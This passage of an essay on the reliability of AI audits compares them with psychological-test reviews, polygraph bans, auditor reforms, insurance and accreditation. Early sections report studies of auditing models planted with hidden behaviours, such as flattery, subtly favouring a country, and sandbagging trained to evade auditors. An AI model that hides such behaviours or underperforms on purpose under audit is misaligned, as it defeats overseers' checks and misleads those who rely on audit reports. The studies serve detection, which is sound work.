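In a larger trial, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right 36% of the time. The best additional tool, which gave the model many unfinished texts to continue, raised this to 58%. The average across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained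 the models not to confess it.

Suppose, as before, that one company in five has a serious fault and that auditors raise no false alarms. If audits find 58% of faults, about 10% of companies with clean reports still have a serious fault. If audits find only 22%, that share is 16%, which is not much better than the 20% a customer would face with no audit. The investigator was a small model working alone, and a stronger one would probably do better. Commercial auditors could take the same test, and an AI company's board could ask to see an auditor's results before hiring it.

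### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

These figures are only useful if planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones, but they could be easier or harder. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small part of it in ways that tools can read, which may make planted flaws too easy to find. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models specifically to hide sandbagging from auditors, which may make it harder to find than in a model that learned to sandbag by accident, where the written reasoning might reveal it.

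The method used to plant a hidden rule can also damage a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. After this training, some models gave one-word answers even when asked for reasons. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models on the same rules by a different method, which restored much of their general ability. A tool that reads a model's internal states improved most at revealing the rule where general ability recovered most.

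A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from another collection. The tool's success at revealing the planted behaviour correlated at .76 with the model's score on a general-knowledge test. In both collections, clumsy planting seems to have made the tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model. An auditor's score in a trial therefore depends partly on who built the models. The sensible response is to plant flaws in several ways and report each result separately.

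Researchers could also test auditors on flaws that arose naturally. A developer could give auditors an old version of a model and see whether they find a fault that was discovered only later. The auditors would have to be unaware of the fault, which is hard to ensure if it was in the news.

Even a realistic trial measures an auditor's skill but not its willingness to upset a client. A regulator could test both by slipping a flawed model into an ordinary paid audit without telling the auditor. Auditors who knew this might happen would see a greater risk of exposure whenever they softened a report. The AI company would have to cooperate, though, and keep the test secret from the auditor it was paying.

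### Independent reviews and full reporting

Reviews of published tests have a much longer history. In 1938 Oscar Buros of Rutgers University had 133 experts rate tests for the first *Mental Measurements Yearbook*. According to an old newspaper article on the Buros Center for Testing's *About Oscar Buros* page, publishers who saw advance copies appealed to him "in the name of common decency" to stop the presses. Some broke off contact with him, but he went ahead with a second yearbook, this time with 245 experts.

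The series is now in its 22nd edition, with reviews of more than 150 tests, according to the Buros Center for Testing. But the centre reviews a test only if the publisher submits it, according to a Carlow University library guide. The publisher of a poor test can therefore avoid review, and a buyer who finds no review can't tell whether the publisher was hiding something.

The Dutch Committee on Testing (COTAN) provides better evidence of what reviews achieve. *The Dutch review process for evaluating the quality of psychological tests* (Evers, Sijtsma and colleagues, 2010) describes how COTAN reviews tests. Two anonymous experts independently rate each test as good, sufficient or insufficient on seven criteria, and nobody may rate a colleague's test. In 1980, COTAN replaced its earlier system of giving each test a single overall grade, partly because tests with quite different strengths could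 get the same grade. Summing up an AI audit in one level or score would create the same problem.

The following figures are the shares of Dutch tests that COTAN rated insufficient on four of the criteria.

| Criterion | 1982 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the testing materials | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| Norms (scores of a comparison group) | 69% | 59% | 56% |
| Reliability | 46% | 33% | 32% |
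| Criterion validity | Not rated separately | 67% | 59% |

The last row shows little real progress. In 2009 COTAN didn't rate 12% of the tests on criterion validity, because their publishers did not intend them to predict anything. Of the tests it did rate, 68% were insufficient, almost the same as in 2000. Evers and colleagues explain that most of the insufficient tests had no research on criterion validity. Publishers seem to have made the fairly cheap improvements and skipped the expensive studies that would show whether a test predicts anything.

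Some evidence suggests that Dutch buyers pay attention to COTAN's ratings. Evers and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, report that some government bodies require the agencies they fund to use only tests that COTAN rates at least sufficient, and that companies often ask for "COTAN-proof" tests when they invite bids. Nobody seems to have measured whether a bad rating reduces a test's sales. "COTAN-proof" is also a vague demand. According to *De COTAN Documentatie is vernieuwd*, by the ratings' publisher, Boom Uitgevers, COTAN gives no general seal of approval and doesn't advise against using tests that it rates insufficient.

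Reviewers can judge only the evidence they see, so reviews work best alongside full reporting. Sellers could be required to register every validation study, and AI companies to register every outside audit, before anyone knows the result. In the earlier example, a company hired five honest auditors and published only the most favourable report. With a register, readers would see that four reports were missing. A regulator would have to check that companies registered everything, or the register would have the same gaps as New York's audits of hiring software. Companies might object that even the existence of some tests is confidential, but the regulator could keep those entries private and publish only how many there are.

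### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and repeating some of their measurements made false reports much rarer. These changes directly target the auditor's wish to keep a client. But Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a regulator with the power to close them, while the White House accord covers six companies that choose their own auditors. Assigning auditors at random would require the companies to give up that choice, either voluntarily or because a government made them.

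Funding would be the easy part to arrange. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, each of the six companies could pay that amount into a fund in advance, so the payment wouldn't depend on what its auditor reported. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying for outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. It also suggests appointing audit firms from a pool according to their expertise, which would avoid sending a specialist in biological weapons to assess a company's cybersecurity. An official could still choose at random among the firms qualified for a particular audit.

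If only three firms were qualified, each company would get the same firm about every third year, and the two could still become friendly. The auditor might also hope to sell the company other services. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of this kind, often because they also do consulting work. With so few audits, it would also be better to repeat part of every audit than to repeat a sample of them. In Gujarat, engineers repeated 20% of the readings, but 20% of six audits a year is about one.

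*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to model a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones. If auditors earn a bonus for each unsafe company they catch, but companies behave safely whenever they face a good auditor, good auditors catch nobody and earn no bonus, so they stop investing in better methods. Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor unless evidence emerges that it missed something it should have found.

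A simplified version of the argument shows what this requires. Suppose a good audit costs c more than a poor one, the government pays g for either, and q is the chance that the government discovers what a poor audit missed. A good auditor then earns g − c and a poor one earns g(1 − q) on average, so quality pays when:

q × g > c

If a good audit costs $1 million more and the payment is $5 million, the government has to discover more than one in five of the poor auditor's misses. Bova et al. acknowledge that it therefore needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies. Their main model has 50 AI companies, and the benefits were weaker with about ten, which is closer to the real market. Nobody has tried the scheme on auditors of AI.

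### Liability and insurance

If people harmed by a faulty AI system could sue the auditor who approved it, slanting a report would cost the auditor more, though never more than it owns. Auditors might also respond by promising less, for example by examining a narrow part of the system and adding a long disclaimer.

Making the AI company liable gives it a reason to find its own faults, but also a reason to buy assessments that look good in court. The Office of Technology Assessment found an example in the market for integrity tests. American employers feared lawsuits for "negligent hiring", in which a victim blames an employer for hiring a dangerous or incompetent person. Publishers did not necessarily claim that their tests could identify violent applicants, but suggested that employers could cite the tests as evidence of careful screening. Liability will favour accurate assessments only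 if courts ask whether the assessment worked.

An insurer has a better reason to care about accuracy, because it pays when things go wrong. It could charge less to companies that pass demanding audits, and drop auditors whose clients kept making claims. For common harms, it could learn from its own records which auditors to trust. If it insured 1,000 similar AI agents and 50 of them led to claims in a year, it could estimate the annual risk at 5%, give or take about a percentage point.

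An insurer would have almost no past catastrophes to learn from. Suppose six companies operate for ten years without one. By the rule of three, the yearly risk for each company could still be as high as 5% (3/60 company-years). If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, a fair annual premium for each company could be anything from almost nothing to $500 million. The insurer would have to rely on experts' judgement, and probably on the same audits whose accuracy it was supposed to encourage.

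Partnership on AI expects insurance and assurance to strengthen each other eventually. This seems most plausible for businesses that buy ordinary AI agents, the market AIUC-1 serves. Even there, a certifier would want its certificates to be accurate if it had to pay part of each claim, but if it only earned a fee for arranging the insurance, it would mainly want to sell more policies.

### Accreditation

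Accreditation is meant to help buyers who can't judge an assessor themselves. An accreditation body checks that the assessor has properly trained staff, has rules on conflicts of interest, and keeps proper records. This can exclude incompetent firms and obvious frauds. But an assessor can meet all these requirements and still miss most of the faults in the systems it examines, just as a well-trained interviewer can follow a procedure that doesn't predict job performance.

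Accreditation would tell buyers more if it included known-answer trials. Chemical and medical laboratories already do something similar, by analysing samples whose contents the organizer knows. An accreditor of AI auditors could send each firm a few models every year, some with planted flaws and some without, and publish the results. Using more models would measure a firm's success rate more precisely. A firm that found eight of ten flaws could have a true success rate as low as 44%, compared with about 71% for one that found 80 of 100. Building 100 realistic flawed models would be expensive, but every firm could use the same set as long as nobody leaked the answers.

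### Public auditors

A government could also do the assessing itself, as the UK AI Security Institute already does for some dangers. A public body has no clients to lose, and with legal powers it wouldn't have to please a company to keep its access. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, to find out when governments take on this work. They scored each industry's "criticality", which combines the harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about risks, the cost of checking companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information.

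Public bodies were more involved where failures could do more harm. In aviation, they help design the audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and comparatively harmless, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government only oversees those firms. Public bodies were also more involved where a few companies dominated the industry, partly because a government can examine a few companies more easily than thousands.

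Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of advanced AI, such as those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could audit management procedures and security under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this, who would be hard to recruit because AI companies want the same people.

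The comparison describes what governments do and did not measure whether the audits worked. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of criticality from that of history or politics. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that public auditors are more accurate. New York City's department had no commercial reason to overlook problems with hiring software, yet it missed most of those that the State Comptroller found. A public auditor can be underfunded or uninterested, so somebody should recheck its work too.

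### Banning an assessment

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is blunter. It bars most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take a lie-detector test, or punishing them for refusing, according to Samuel Merritt University's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*. The law doesn't apply to federal, state or local governments, so it left the polygraph in place for security screening, where most of those who fail are innocent.

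The 1988 polygraph ban seems to have removed most of the market at once. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, put the reduction at 85% of existing tests. Americans had been taking about 2 million tests a year, so this would mean roughly 1.7 million fewer. Published criticism did not have a comparable effect on graphology or the unstructured interview.

But employers still wanted to know who would steal from them. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a widespread belief that the 1988 federal polygraph ban had renewed interest in written integrity tests, which had existed since the 1920s. The timing fits, and the tests served the same purpose, but the agency gave no sales figures from before and after the ban. Employers also had other reasons to buy the tests, including low cost and fear of negligent-hiring lawsuits. Some states had already restricted polygraphs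 before 1988, so a researcher with publishers' old sales records could check whether sales of integrity tests grew faster in states where the federal ban changed the rules more.

It is hard to say whether applicants were better off with integrity tests than with polygraphs. The questionnaires are less intimidating, but between 30% and 60% of the people who took them failed. The Office of Technology Assessment also worried that a consistent test would keep rejecting the same honest people. Suppose 40% of honest applicants fail a test. If five employers use it and scores never change, the same 40% will fail at all five. If the employers use unrelated methods with the same error rate, only about 1% will fail at all five (0.4⁵).

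A ban removes one product without changing why people bought it or helping them judge the next one. If a regulator banned a worthless AI safety certificate, companies that wanted something to show their customers would probably look for another. The ban would do more good if the regulator also required evidence that any replacement was accurate.
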